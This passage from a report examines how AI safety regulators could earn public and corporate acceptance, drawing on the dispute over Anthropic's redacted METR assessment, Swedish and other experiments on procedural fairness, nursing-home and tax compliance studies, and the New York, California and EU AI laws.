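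On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that the company could instead justify each redaction. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the same commercial reason for all the redactions. White accepted that redacting the report "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

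Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. So the published reason made at least one reader more suspicious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in exchange for getting the assessment at all. Both men follow AI closely, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the teacher would respond.

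Byrne also narrowed his request to a confidential copy by 11 December. That makes Anthropic's stated reason easier to test. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so the risk of helping a competitor is much smaller than with publication. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but if it refuses again it will need a better explanation than it has given so far.

### Substitutes for full disclosure

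Whoever holds dangerous or valuable information will sometimes be right to keep it from the public. An AI agency that withheld such information would need another way to convince people that it had good grounds for its decision.

It could **publish its reasons and keep the evidence sealed**. In the licence case, it might announce that the model had cut the power in 7 of 20 attempts on a simulated grid, that grid engineers thought the method would work on a real one, and that the company's safeguards had failed to stop it. The software owner could then dispute specific claims, while an attacker would learn very little. Of the possible substitutes, this one has the most support from research on public attitudes, because it resembles the decisions in the school experiments that were made in private but carefully explained. But those experiments don't show whether people would accept an authority's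 claim that the evidence is too dangerous to show them, or see it as an excuse.

The agency could also let a cleared reviewer examine everything and report whether the conclusion follows. METR has played this role for Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public would miss. But the teacher then has to trust METR instead of the company. A committee of elected politicians might reassure her more, since the company didn't choose them, but they would probably need technical help to understand what they read. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the material.

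Since the late 1990s, British courts have used cleared reviewers in deportation cases that depend on secret intelligence. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person facing deportation, but generally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing it. Many special advocates have called such proceedings unfair. A company that lost its licence on sealed evidence might well say the same, although it would at least know its own model. None of the experiments described above tested whether the public thinks better of a decision when a cleared reviewer has approved it, so any claim that it does is conjecture.

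A third possibility is a **summary of what is missing**, like METR's table. How much this reassures readers depends on what the summary contains. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, and said that none had affected METR's conclusions. By contrast, readers of the Anthropic assessment learned that they were missing most of the best evidence.

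A list of redactions also misses what a company leaves out in other ways. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an Anthropic risk report from February, notes that there were no specific redactions to comment on, but that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A useful summary would therefore list tests the company cancelled and evidence it never offered for publication, as well as passages it removed.

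Who writes the summary also matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the company had exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close it was to a doubling.

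The idea that a candid summary makes people more willing to accept a decision is also conjecture. Ruder and Woods's results give some reason to doubt it, because drawing attention to a missing procedure could make a rule seem less legitimate, and pointing out missing evidence might do the same. If so, an agency that cared only about approval would do better to hide its redactions, at least for as long as they went undiscovered.

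## How much procedure matters to people who dislike the outcome

When an agency announces a decision that half the country hates, people may care more about the decision than about whether the agency held hearings, appointed neutral officials and published its reasons. Feinstein's participants, for example, gave low ratings to the decision to allow more pollution, no matter who had made it.

*Outcome favourability* is how closely a decision matches what a person wanted, whether from self-interest or principle. The software owner wanted the agency to license the model so that he could sell a product. A doctor might have wanted the same because she thought it would speed up cancer research. The agency's refusal is an unfavourable outcome for both.

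In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) compared the effects of outcome and procedure. They concluded that a democratic government can do little to make people accept an unwelcome policy by changing how it decides.

### Twenty-seven experiments in Sweden

In 18 of the experiments, people read about an imaginary decision, usually on whether to ban religious symbols from local schools. They first said whether they wanted the ban. Then they read what the decision was and whether expert administrators, local politicians or citizens voting in a referendum had made it. In most cases the researchers chose the decision at random, so chance determined who got their way.

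The other nine experiments took place in real classrooms. The researchers gave each class an average of about $290 to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. They randomly picked the procedure each class would use to decide. Some classes voted, and others left the decision to an expert or to representatives. Some experiments also varied details, such as whether pupils could discuss the options first or whether the ballot was secret.

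Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how fair things had been when the decision was made and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision." The second rating measures decision acceptance, not perceived legitimacy.

People were significantly more willing to accept the decision when they got their way in all 27 experiments, while the procedure had a significant overall effect in only seven. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice as large as that of the procedure, but their figures mostly show a wider gap. The ratio was close to two to one in only three experiments, and in eight, acceptance was slightly lower under the procedure the researchers expected people to prefer. On a simple average of the 27 results, getting one's way raised acceptance by 33 per cent of the length of the scale, and the more participatory or open procedure raised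 it by 4 per cent. That average is rough because the experiments came from only 12 rounds of data collection and some shared participants.

The referendum was probably the most effective procedure available, but few governments can hold one on every difficult question. An AI agency's realistic options are mostly decisions by experts or by elected representatives, and which of the two decided rarely affected acceptance. Giving people a say before an expert decided also had little effect. Pupils who could discuss how to use the money thought the process was fairer, by about one point out of seven, but were hardly any more willing to accept the result.

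Procedure mattered most relative to the outcome in an experiment where, in some classes, the organisers sided with the option that had lost the vote and made pupils vote again. Staying neutral raised acceptance by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.249. This was one experiment with 210 pupils, but it suggests that an agency may gain more by avoiding blatant bias than by improving a procedure that is already decent.

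Most of the earlier participants were teenagers, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel. They chose a question that Swedes were arguing about at the time, whether a municipality should ban begging. People read that either the local council or a referendum had decided for or against a ban. Those who got the decision they wanted were about 2.5 points more willing to accept it on the seven-point scale. Holding a referendum changed acceptance by about 0.14 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

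Arnesen found much the same in two other experiments on the general population, reported in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*. People considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference.

### How the effects add up

In the original theory, a fair procedure makes people feel fairly treated, and that feeling makes them accept the decision. Esaiasson and colleagues kept both steps but added two effects of the outcome. People who get what they want are more willing to accept the decision for that reason alone. They also tend to think the procedure was fairer, which makes them even more willing to accept it.

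The table shows effect sizes from two experiments. In the first, 312 adults recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station read that either experts or a referendum had decided about religious symbols in schools. The second is the begging experiment. All measures run from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.1 equals 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

| Effect | Religious symbols | Begging |
|---|---|---|
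| Referendum on perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.123 |
| Perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.378 | 0.467 |
| Referendum on acceptance, directly | −0.011 | −0.034 |
| Getting one's way on perceived fairness | 0.196 | 0.258 |
| Getting one's way on acceptance, directly | 0.323 | 0.295 |
| **Total effect of the referendum** | **0.097** | **0.024** |
| **Total effect of getting one's way** | **0.397** | **0.416** |

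To find how much the referendum on religious symbols raised acceptance by seeming fairer, multiply the first two numbers:

0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108

Under the theory, this should be the procedure's whole effect. The direct effect of −0.011 is indistinguishable from zero and brings the total down to 0.097.

The outcome has a direct effect of 0.323. It also raises perceived fairness by 0.196, and that has to be multiplied by 0.378 as before:

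0.323 + (0.196 × 0.378) = 0.397

Getting one's way mattered about four times as much as having a referendum. The referendum's effect is small because it depends on two links, from the referendum to perceived fairness and from perceived fairness to acceptance, and each link weakens it. Even if a referendum moved people halfway up the fairness scale, and moving all the way up raised acceptance by half, the referendum would raise acceptance by only a quarter.

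Suppose one traveller in the first experiment loses a referendum and another gets what he wants from the experts. The model predicts that the loser will think her procedure was slightly fairer than he thinks his was (0.285 versus 0.196). But it also predicts that she will be less willing to accept the result, by 0.300, or about 1.8 points on a seven-point scale.

### Why surveys of fairness promise too much

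If a pollster asked the same travellers only how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, the two answers would be closely related. An official who read the results might conclude that moving people from "very unfair" to "very fair" would raise acceptance by more than two points.

But an official can choose only the process, not how fair people think it is, and switching from experts to a referendum moved perceived fairness by less than a third of the scale. The pollster's figure would also be too high if she hadn't recorded who got the outcome they wanted. Winners tend to give high ratings for both fairness and acceptance, so the two would be correlated even if perceived fairness had no effect on acceptance.

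Few studies of fair procedures have tested experimentally whether the procedure affects people's acceptance of a decision. In 2009, Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 journal articles on the subject and found only 52 in which researchers had varied the procedure experimentally. Just three of those measured whether people accepted a decision.

Esaiasson and colleagues have to assume in their model that feeling fairly treated makes people accept a decision. The reverse is possible, since someone who has decided to put up with a ban may call the process fair to justify that choice. The researchers admit that they have probably oversimplified this. The mistake would affect their estimate of how much of the procedure's effect passes through perceived fairness, but not their estimate of the total effect, because they assigned the procedures at random.

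Critics could also object to comparing the two totals, because winning and losing are as far apart as two outcomes can be, while most of the procedures were ones a Swede might consider normal. Comparing an honest referendum with a rigged one would probably have shown a larger effect of procedure, as the classroom experiment with the repeated vote suggests. The results are therefore a good guide to what a reasonably fair government can gain by becoming fairer, but not to what it could lose by becoming corrupt.

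### General policies and personal encounters

These results seem to conflict with those from the Queensland checkpoints, where drivers responded to a few polite sentences, but those drivers were dealing with someone who was making a decision about them. A ban on begging applies to everyone in town, and adopting it doesn't involve treating any particular resident well or badly. Residents may also have had opinions about begging for years.

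Leung, Tong and Lind (2007), in *Realpolitik versus fair process*, tested this difference in three studies of decisions that affected a whole group. People's endorsement of a decision depended more on whether it was good for the group than on whether the procedure was fair. Researchers usually find the opposite for decisions about individuals. However, when people judged the authority that made the decision, procedure mattered more than outcome.

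People who identified strongly with the group put even more weight on the outcome and less on the procedure. This fits poorly with the theory that people value fair treatment as a sign of their standing in the group. If that theory were right, committed members would care most about procedure. Perhaps people who care about a group mainly want what is good for it. If so, patriotic voters who think AI will decide their country's future would be especially hard to win over with a fair process.

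A licence refusal belongs to both categories. For the chief executive, it is a decision about her own company, much like a refused building permit, so the research on personal encounters is the better guide to how she will react. The teacher and the software owner will see it as a policy. The law that requires licences is a general policy for all three.

A Portuguese study gives some support to the finding that people judge authorities by their procedures. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, adapted the Swedish design and asked 939 people to imagine that their mayor was choosing between restoring run-down historic buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility. Some people read that he had first let citizens speak at a public meeting, and others that he had decided in a closed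 one. Other versions varied neutrality and transparency. The researchers then asked how satisfied people were with the city council, rather than whether they accepted the decision.

This time procedure mattered about twice as much as outcome. In the versions about voice, the standardised effects were 0.42 for procedure and 0.20 for getting one's way. The results for neutrality and transparency were similar. Fair procedures also made people more inclined to vote for the mayor.

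The change of question may not be the only reason for the reversal. Magalhães and Abril compared good procedures with plainly bad ones, such as a mayor who consulted only local politicians from his own party. Few people would be angry about either way of spending the money. They also recruited participants through social networks and email. And satisfaction with a council is a form of support, not perceived legitimacy.

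### When the outcome is a moral question

Some people who lose are disappointed, and others think the authority has done something wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka studies the second group. She defines a *moral conviction* as a belief that one's attitude on an issue reflects one's basic sense of right and wrong. Researchers ask each person how closely their view is connected to their core moral beliefs. They don't decide in advance which issues are moral, because two people can hold the same view on abortion while only one regards it as a moral question.

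*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and describes how Americans reacted when the Supreme Court let states decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. Researchers had measured beforehand how legitimate people thought the Court was. The strength of people's moral convictions about assisted suicide predicted whether they accepted the decision better than these ratings did. People with strong moral convictions against assisted suicide thought the decision was unfair and not binding, however legitimate they had previously thought the Court was. Researchers found the same pattern after the Court's decision on same-sex marriage.

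That is a serious problem for any authority that hopes to build legitimacy in advance and rely on it when it has to make an unpopular decision. The people who object most strongly may still reject the decision.

In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) varied both the procedure and the outcome of a trial. Students read about a doctor tried for performing an illegal late-term abortion. In one version, the trial was proper. In the other, the prosecutor insulted the doctor in the press, the jury was stacked with people who opposed his views, and the judge stopped him from making a closing statement. The jury then either acquitted or convicted him.

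Students with a strong moral conviction in favour of abortion rights rated their willingness to accept an acquittal at 2.07 and a guilty verdict at −0.58, on a scale from −3 to 3. Students without a strong moral conviction rated theirs at 0.74 for an acquittal and 0.21 for a guilty verdict, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone could tell that the improper trial was less fair, but this had no significant effect on whether they accepted the verdict. Students whose moral convictions the verdict had violated were also more likely to keep a pen that the researchers had lent them.

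Mullen and Nadler's results show that moral conviction makes the outcome matter more, but not that it makes procedure matter less, because procedure had no clear effect on the other students either. Each combination of trial, verdict and conviction had only about 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also included too few opponents of abortion to study their reactions.

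An earlier experiment by Skitka and a colleague, described in the review by Skitka and colleagues, separates the two possibilities better. People read about a defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante before the trial began. They thought his death was equally fair in both cases when they were sure he was guilty, and equally unfair in both when they were sure he was innocent. Due process affected their view of the outcome only when they didn't know whether he was guilty.

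Tyler has disputed the idea that moral conviction overrides procedure. He and Jaime Napier questioned the evidence in 2008, and Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended it in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*. They reported that among people with strong convictions, how fair they thought the procedure was *before* the decision had little or no effect on whether they accepted the decision. The timing matters because, as the Swedish model shows, ratings collected afterward already include people's reaction to winning or losing, which makes procedure look more influential than it was. Skitka and Mullen have the better test on this point, although moral convictions aren't randomly assigned, and people who have them may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

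### What losers gain from a fair procedure

An agency can't let everyone win, so it may be unreasonable to judge a fair procedure by whether it makes losers as content as winners. Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien argue this in *Process vs. Outcome?* (2022). They would compare people who lose under a participatory procedure with people who lose when politicians decide without one, as usually happens.

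They applied this test to 12 experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In one Dutch experiment, people watched a cartoon in which their town had to decide whether to house 150 Syrian refugees. In one version the council made the decision itself, and in another it followed the advice of 40 residents chosen by lot. People thought the process was fairer when the residents advised the council, whether or not they wanted the refugee centre. In all 12 experiments, people rated the participatory process fairer, even when the result went against them.

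This is good evidence that losers notice procedure. But Werner and Marien measured perceived fairness, not acceptance, and nine of their experiments reuse the Swedish data. The distinction between fairness and acceptance matters in one of those nine, the begging experiment. According to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*, losers rated the referendum 0.20 higher for fairness than a decision by the council, on a scale from 0 to 1, while winners rated it only 0.06 higher. Yet across the whole sample, the referendum barely changed willingness to accept the decision.

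In *Organizing consent*, Grimes (2006) repeatedly surveyed people who had something real to lose in a large land-use dispute. She found that those who thought the process was fair trusted the authority more and were more willing to accept its decision. But she studied how fair people *thought* the process was, so her results don't show how much changing the process would have increased trust or acceptance.

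Marien and Anna Kern followed a real referendum in a Belgian neighbourhood, surveying 1,049 people there and in a similar neighbourhood that didn't hold one. Political support rose after the vote, but only because the winners became more supportive. Feeling involved or thinking the process was fair did not explain the rise. But the losers' support didn't fall significantly, even on a contested issue, and a government might reasonably accept that result.

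Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over time, even if they don't persuade people to accept a particular decision. Leung and colleagues' results also suggest this, but none of the Swedish experiments lasted long enough to test it. The Supreme Court research suggests that such trust would help least on issues people see as moral.

People who dislike a decision may accept it partly because they expect a fair chance of winning next time. A study of the *effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* examines what happens when they keep losing. An agency that always sided with the same people could lose the others' acceptance, even if it ran its hearings well.

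What the losing side's politicians say may also matter. In one experiment, reported in the online appendix *S.I. 6 Effects on losers*, a "good loser" message raised the average fairness rating that people on the losing side gave the decision from 3.74 to 4.09. A message from a politician who only lamented the loss had no clear effect. An agency can't write such messages for its opponents, but it can avoid humiliating them and make it easier for them to concede.

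### Rules that seem too weak or too strict

A compromise on AI safety could disappoint people on both sides. The teacher might think a rule lets companies release dangerous models, while the software owner might think the same rule blocks useful ones. Polls suggest that many more Americans want additional regulation than want less, so more of the public would probably share the teacher's objection to a mild rule. None of the experiments described here involved AI, so any prediction about how these two would react is an extrapolation.

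Both would probably say the process was biased, even if it wasn't, with the teacher blaming industry lobbyists and the owner blaming alarmists. The Swedish results suggest that disappointed people will complain about almost any procedure. Complaints from both sides are therefore weak evidence that officials have found the right balance, though officials sometimes treat them as a sign of it.

Fair procedure may matter least to people who think a rule is too weak because they fear a catastrophe. Many of them would see the question as a moral one. The chance of a better decision later would also be little comfort, since they believe a bad enough mistake now could be permanent. Even if a fair hearing persuaded them that the agency is honest, they might still campaign to overturn the rule.

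Some people who think a rule is too strict will be just as hard to persuade, such as a patient who believes the delay will cost her life, or a programmer who thinks the state has no right to control software. The owner may be easier to persuade if he has lost only money. Even so, the Swedish experiments suggest that a good procedure would make him only slightly more willing to accept the refusal. Changing the rule to suit him would increase his acceptance far more, but then the teacher would lose out.

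The vigilante experiment suggests that a fair procedure could have more influence on people who haven't decided whether a model is dangerous. They have no "correct" answer to compare with the agency's decision, so they may judge the agency by how it reached that decision. There may be fewer undecided people after an accident or an election campaign has led the public to take sides.

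## Licences and mandatory evaluations

Licences and mandatory evaluations bind a few companies, but the agency in charge has to persuade both those companies and the public that the rules are legitimate. Behaviour that persuades one group may alarm the other. Some of the best evidence about companies comes from nursing home regulation and tax collection, where officials deal with the same businesses year after year.

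### How businesses respond to officials

In 1987 the Australian government took over the inspection of nursing homes and set 31 standards for them, covering matters from health care to residents' privacy. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, used the new system to test whether fair inspections make an organisation comply. Teams of two or more inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, rated it on every standard and discussed the ratings with staff before finalising them. Teams visited 341 homes a second time, mostly 18 to 20 months later, so the researchers could see which had improved. The researchers also asked the homes' directors how fair the inspectors had been.

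Directors who thought the process was fair tended to be more satisfied with the whole inspection scheme (a correlation of .54). The ratings their homes received were only weakly related to their satisfaction. But neither directors' overall view of the inspectors' fairness nor their fear of punishment predicted which homes improved.

Nursing homes improved more when directors thought that inspectors had listened to them and that what they said had influenced the ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite call this control, which is close to voice. Praise also seemed to help. Homes whose inspectors used praise one standard deviation more than average met about 1.5 more of the 31 standards at the second visit than otherwise similar homes.

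Directors gave their views after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors more kindly. Persuasive directors might also have talked inspectors into higher ratings, though this seems unlikely because inspectors who independently rated the same 50 homes agreed almost perfectly. The homes were small organisations whose directors agreed, on average, with 28.5 of the 31 ratings, whereas an AI agency and a company it has refused a licence would disagree about much more.

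Even so, the results suggest that the chief executive should meet the testers before they finalise their findings. Resentment can also affect who pays for a penalty. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of a US nursing-home association warning that an owner who thought a fine was unfair would take the money out of the residents' food budget. An AI company could similarly take a fine out of its safety team's budget.

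For a 2004 paper, the social scientist Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,292 Australians with a grievance against the tax office, which had accused them of avoiding tax. Those who thought the office had acted fairly trusted it more and resisted it less. In *Nurturing regulatory compliance* (2009), Murphy, Tyler and Curtis analysed surveys about taxation, social security and law enforcement, and found that fair treatment mattered more for compliance among people who questioned the legitimacy of the law itself than among people who accepted it.

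That finding is encouraging for an agency dealing with an executive who thinks government should not license software. But it is hard to reconcile with Skitka's finding that strong moral objections can outweigh belief in a court's legitimacy. Perhaps people will obey a law they reject if the officials enforcing it treat them decently, but still not accept the law. Murphy and colleagues relied on surveys, however, which leaves doubt about whether decent treatment causes compliance.

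*A Letter from the Tax Office* (Wenzel, 2006) avoided that problem with a field experiment on 2,052 Australian taxpayers with small businesses who had missed a filing deadline. Each received one of three reminders at random. The standard letter was brief and mentioned penalties. The second also explained why the office collects taxes and imposes penalties. The third added sympathy instead, under headings such as "We believe in your honesty". About 45.8 per cent of people filed after the standard letter and 51.4 per cent after the sympathetic one. The explanatory letter did almost as well as the sympathetic one, though its separate effect could have been due to chance.

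A few fair-minded sentences therefore changed what people did, but filing a late form is a much smaller burden than keeping a model off the market. The result was also hard to repeat. In *Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters*, Wenzel tested nine letters on 500 taxpayers each and called the evidence "weak and inconsistent". Individuals again filed more often after the fairer letters, but companies, partnerships and other non-individual taxpayers filed somewhat less often after a letter that both gave explanations and promised them as a right. In a later Australian experiment, *Trying to Make a Good First Impression*, a friendly welcome letter and a letter about penalties had similar effects on first-time taxpayers, perhaps because either was enough to remind them.

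### Persuasion first, penalties later

Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres set out a strategy called *responsive regulation* in 1992. Officials start with advice and praise. If a company doesn't respond, they move on to warnings, then fines, and finally take away its licence. Braithwaite and Ayres drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected officials to settle most cases near the bottom. *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation* explains that polite requests work better when everyone knows that officials will keep escalating, and when admitting a problem leads to learning while hiding it risks a harsher response.

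The nursing-home research partly supports this. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai) found that homes improved after inspections in which managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) found some evidence that homes complied better when directors thought inspectors were likely to catch violations. Persuasion may therefore work less well for an AI agency that can't see how a company uses its models internally.

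Starting with persuasion also assumes that officials will have time to escalate if it fails. That is reasonable if a company publishes a safety report late, and a reminder like Wenzel's might be enough. It would be reckless if the company was about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first violation could be catastrophic. An AI agency would need to start near the top of the pyramid in such cases and keep persuasion for mistakes that would be tolerable if repeated.

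Persuasion may look to the teacher like *capture*, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. She would see officials praise a company and decline to fine it, as captured officials would.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) examined this problem among Australian nursing-home inspectors. Those who had been senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes to enforcement. Those who hoped to get a job in the industry identified with it more and had more sympathy for its difficulties. But these attitudes explained little of how tough inspectors were in practice. Less reassuringly, tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency.

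The public has had reasons to be suspicious since then. *Changes to quality and compliance visits for nursing homes* describes how failures of care at Oakden, a facility in Adelaide, led the Australian government to commission an independent review of its aged care regulation. In *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, Sheehy (2019) reports that inspectors that year found 45 of the 72 homes run by the company Bupa failing health and safety standards, and blames the design of the regulation. By then Australia had replaced the system that Makkai and Braithwaite studied, so these failures don't show that praise was a mistake, but they do show how hard it would be to defend friendly inspections after a scandal. An AI agency could prepare for a scandal by regularly publishing how many problems it found, how many the companies fixed after a warning, and how many led to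 a penalty.

### The laws in December 2026

The AI safety laws passed by the European Union, California and New York do not require companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

| Where | Status | Main duties of the largest developers | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 | Evaluate the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Not by withholding approval, but they can require a company to withdraw a model |
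| California | In effect since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | No |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Only if the company hasn't filed its paperwork or paid its fees |
| US Congress | Bills and drafts only | Depends on the bill: licences, federal tests or outside verifiers | Under some proposals |

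The EU's AI Act comes closest to an evaluation mandate, but developers can do the evaluations themselves. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice agree to bring in outside evaluators in many cases. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that an Illinois law will follow in 2027. Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026).

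Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of oversight costs. This resembles a licence, but PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* summarises the statement as a list of names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company can file one whatever its tests have found. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) also requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, for which it chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

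The state can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, after notice and a hearing. For more serious failures, such as not reporting an incident, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Executives could easily treat that as a business expense. With penalties this small, compliance depends more on a company's reputation and on whether its executives think the state has the right to make the rule.

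The teacher will see only part of what the companies tell the state. They have to publish their frameworks, but New York's law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out.

### How New York made its law

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that technology companies lobbied against the bill and that Governor Hochul then proposed scaling it back. She signed the original in December 2025 after legislators agreed to pass her changes in 2026.

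The changes replaced a threshold based on the cost of computing power with the $500 million revenue test, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). They also brought the law largely into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

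張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the law for a year, then said they supported it a month after Hochul signed it. So the companies had plenty of opportunity to argue their case and ended up accepting a weaker law. The teacher's only representatives were the politicians she could vote for. These accounts describe lobbying and a bargain between the governor and legislative leaders, but they don't mention any effort to find out what people outside the industry thought, such as the balanced outreach that Feinstein and Walters's participants preferred.

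The public may still get a say in the details, because the final act lets the state make further rules, which New York agencies generally have to open to comment. The state is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University, which 張 says will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the oversight office review companies' frameworks. A public university has no model to sell, so the centre could help keep evaluations neutral. The oversight office is so new that it made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

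### A licence decision from start to finish

Suppose Congress goes further than New York and creates the agency that refused to license the power-grid model. Long before the company applied, the agency would have to set a **threshold** for which models need a licence. Officials might propose requiring one for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in New York's law. People would have voice if they could comment while officials were still willing to change the number. The pilot experiments are fairly good evidence that balanced outreach would improve people's opinion of the agency, but not that it would make them accept a threshold they disliked. The agency should also explain the number, because people might suspect favouritism if it were just above the amount of computation used to train one company's models.

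Who sets the threshold also matters. Abiri argues that important AI rules should have *visible authorship*, meaning they should come from a body that people already recognise as entitled to make them, such as a legislature or a public agency. That body should revise the rules on a schedule and respond to petitions for changes. Abiri is mainly concerned with AI systems' power over people, but his argument applies equally well to a licensing threshold. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legality raised perceived legitimacy among people in China even for policies such as online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. This finding supports his argument but also shows that legal form can make a policy look better than it is.

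When the company applies, it could meet officials to explain what the model is for and which tests might give misleading results. Findings from the nursing homes and the Vietnamese firms suggest that hearing from the company early would make it more cooperative, though the nursing-home finding is only a correlation. The agency should publish a record of the meeting, since the teacher would have good reason to distrust private talks between the company and officials.

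Neutrality matters most during testing. A public body could assign and pay the testers, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. That experiment is good evidence that this makes reports more accurate, but it didn't test whether the public trusted them more. The public body could also have two teams test the same model separately and publish how closely they agreed. Companies might still doubt that the testing was consistent. Australian inspectors agreed almost perfectly when they rated the same nursing homes, yet only about half of the homes' directors thought that inspection teams were consistent.

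Before making its decision, the agency could show the company its draft findings. If the company replied that the testers had given the model tools its customers would never have, the testers could repeat the test. Nursing-home inspectors did something similar when they returned to a home to settle a disputed rating. If the model still failed, the agency could say what must change before it would grant a licence. A New Jersey inspector told Makkai and Braithwaite that homes rarely challenged a ban on new admissions because they could end it by fixing the problem. That is one person's explanation, but it gives some reason to think that telling companies what to fix would help, and an agency would lose little by doing so.

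The agency then publishes its reasons. Abiri recommends a short letter in plain language that connects the facts to factors listed in a public rulebook and explains how officials balanced competing values. A reader should be able to follow it without knowing how the model works. The school experiments by De Fine Licht and colleagues provide moderate evidence that such letters would make the public more willing to accept the procedure. The evidence that they would change what the company does is weaker, because Wenzel's explanatory letters had uncertain effects.

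Finally, the company can **appeal**. Abiri calls this a "second look" and sets demanding conditions for it. The reviewer must be impartial, have guaranteed access to the evidence and be able to correct the decision. Deadlines should be short and public, and the agency shouldn't be able to reject an appeal by ignoring it. A public register would list appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. Speed is especially important for AI because a company that wins after 18 months may have an obsolete model.

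There is little evidence that appeals make companies comply. Australian nursing homes could appeal but rarely did, and many directors had no opinion on whether it was easy to get a complaint heard or a mistake corrected. Those who thought it was easy were happier with the inspection scheme (a correlation of .44), but their homes didn't improve significantly more than others.

An appeal that only companies can use would also do nothing for the teacher. If the agency licensed a model she feared, the company would have no reason to appeal. Officials would risk a lawsuit only when they were strict, which could gradually make them more lenient. Congress could let outside groups challenge licences too, but this would cause more delays and give rivals a way to obstruct each other.

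All of this evidence comes from other fields. None of the experiments described here, including Lundgren and Tallberg's, randomly varied the procedure by which an authority made an AI safety rule. Researchers could test this by telling people about the refusal and randomly varying whether the company had a hearing, whether it could appeal and who paid the testers. It would be most useful to ask people who opposed the refusal whether the agency had the right to make it.

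### Whether licensing protects large companies

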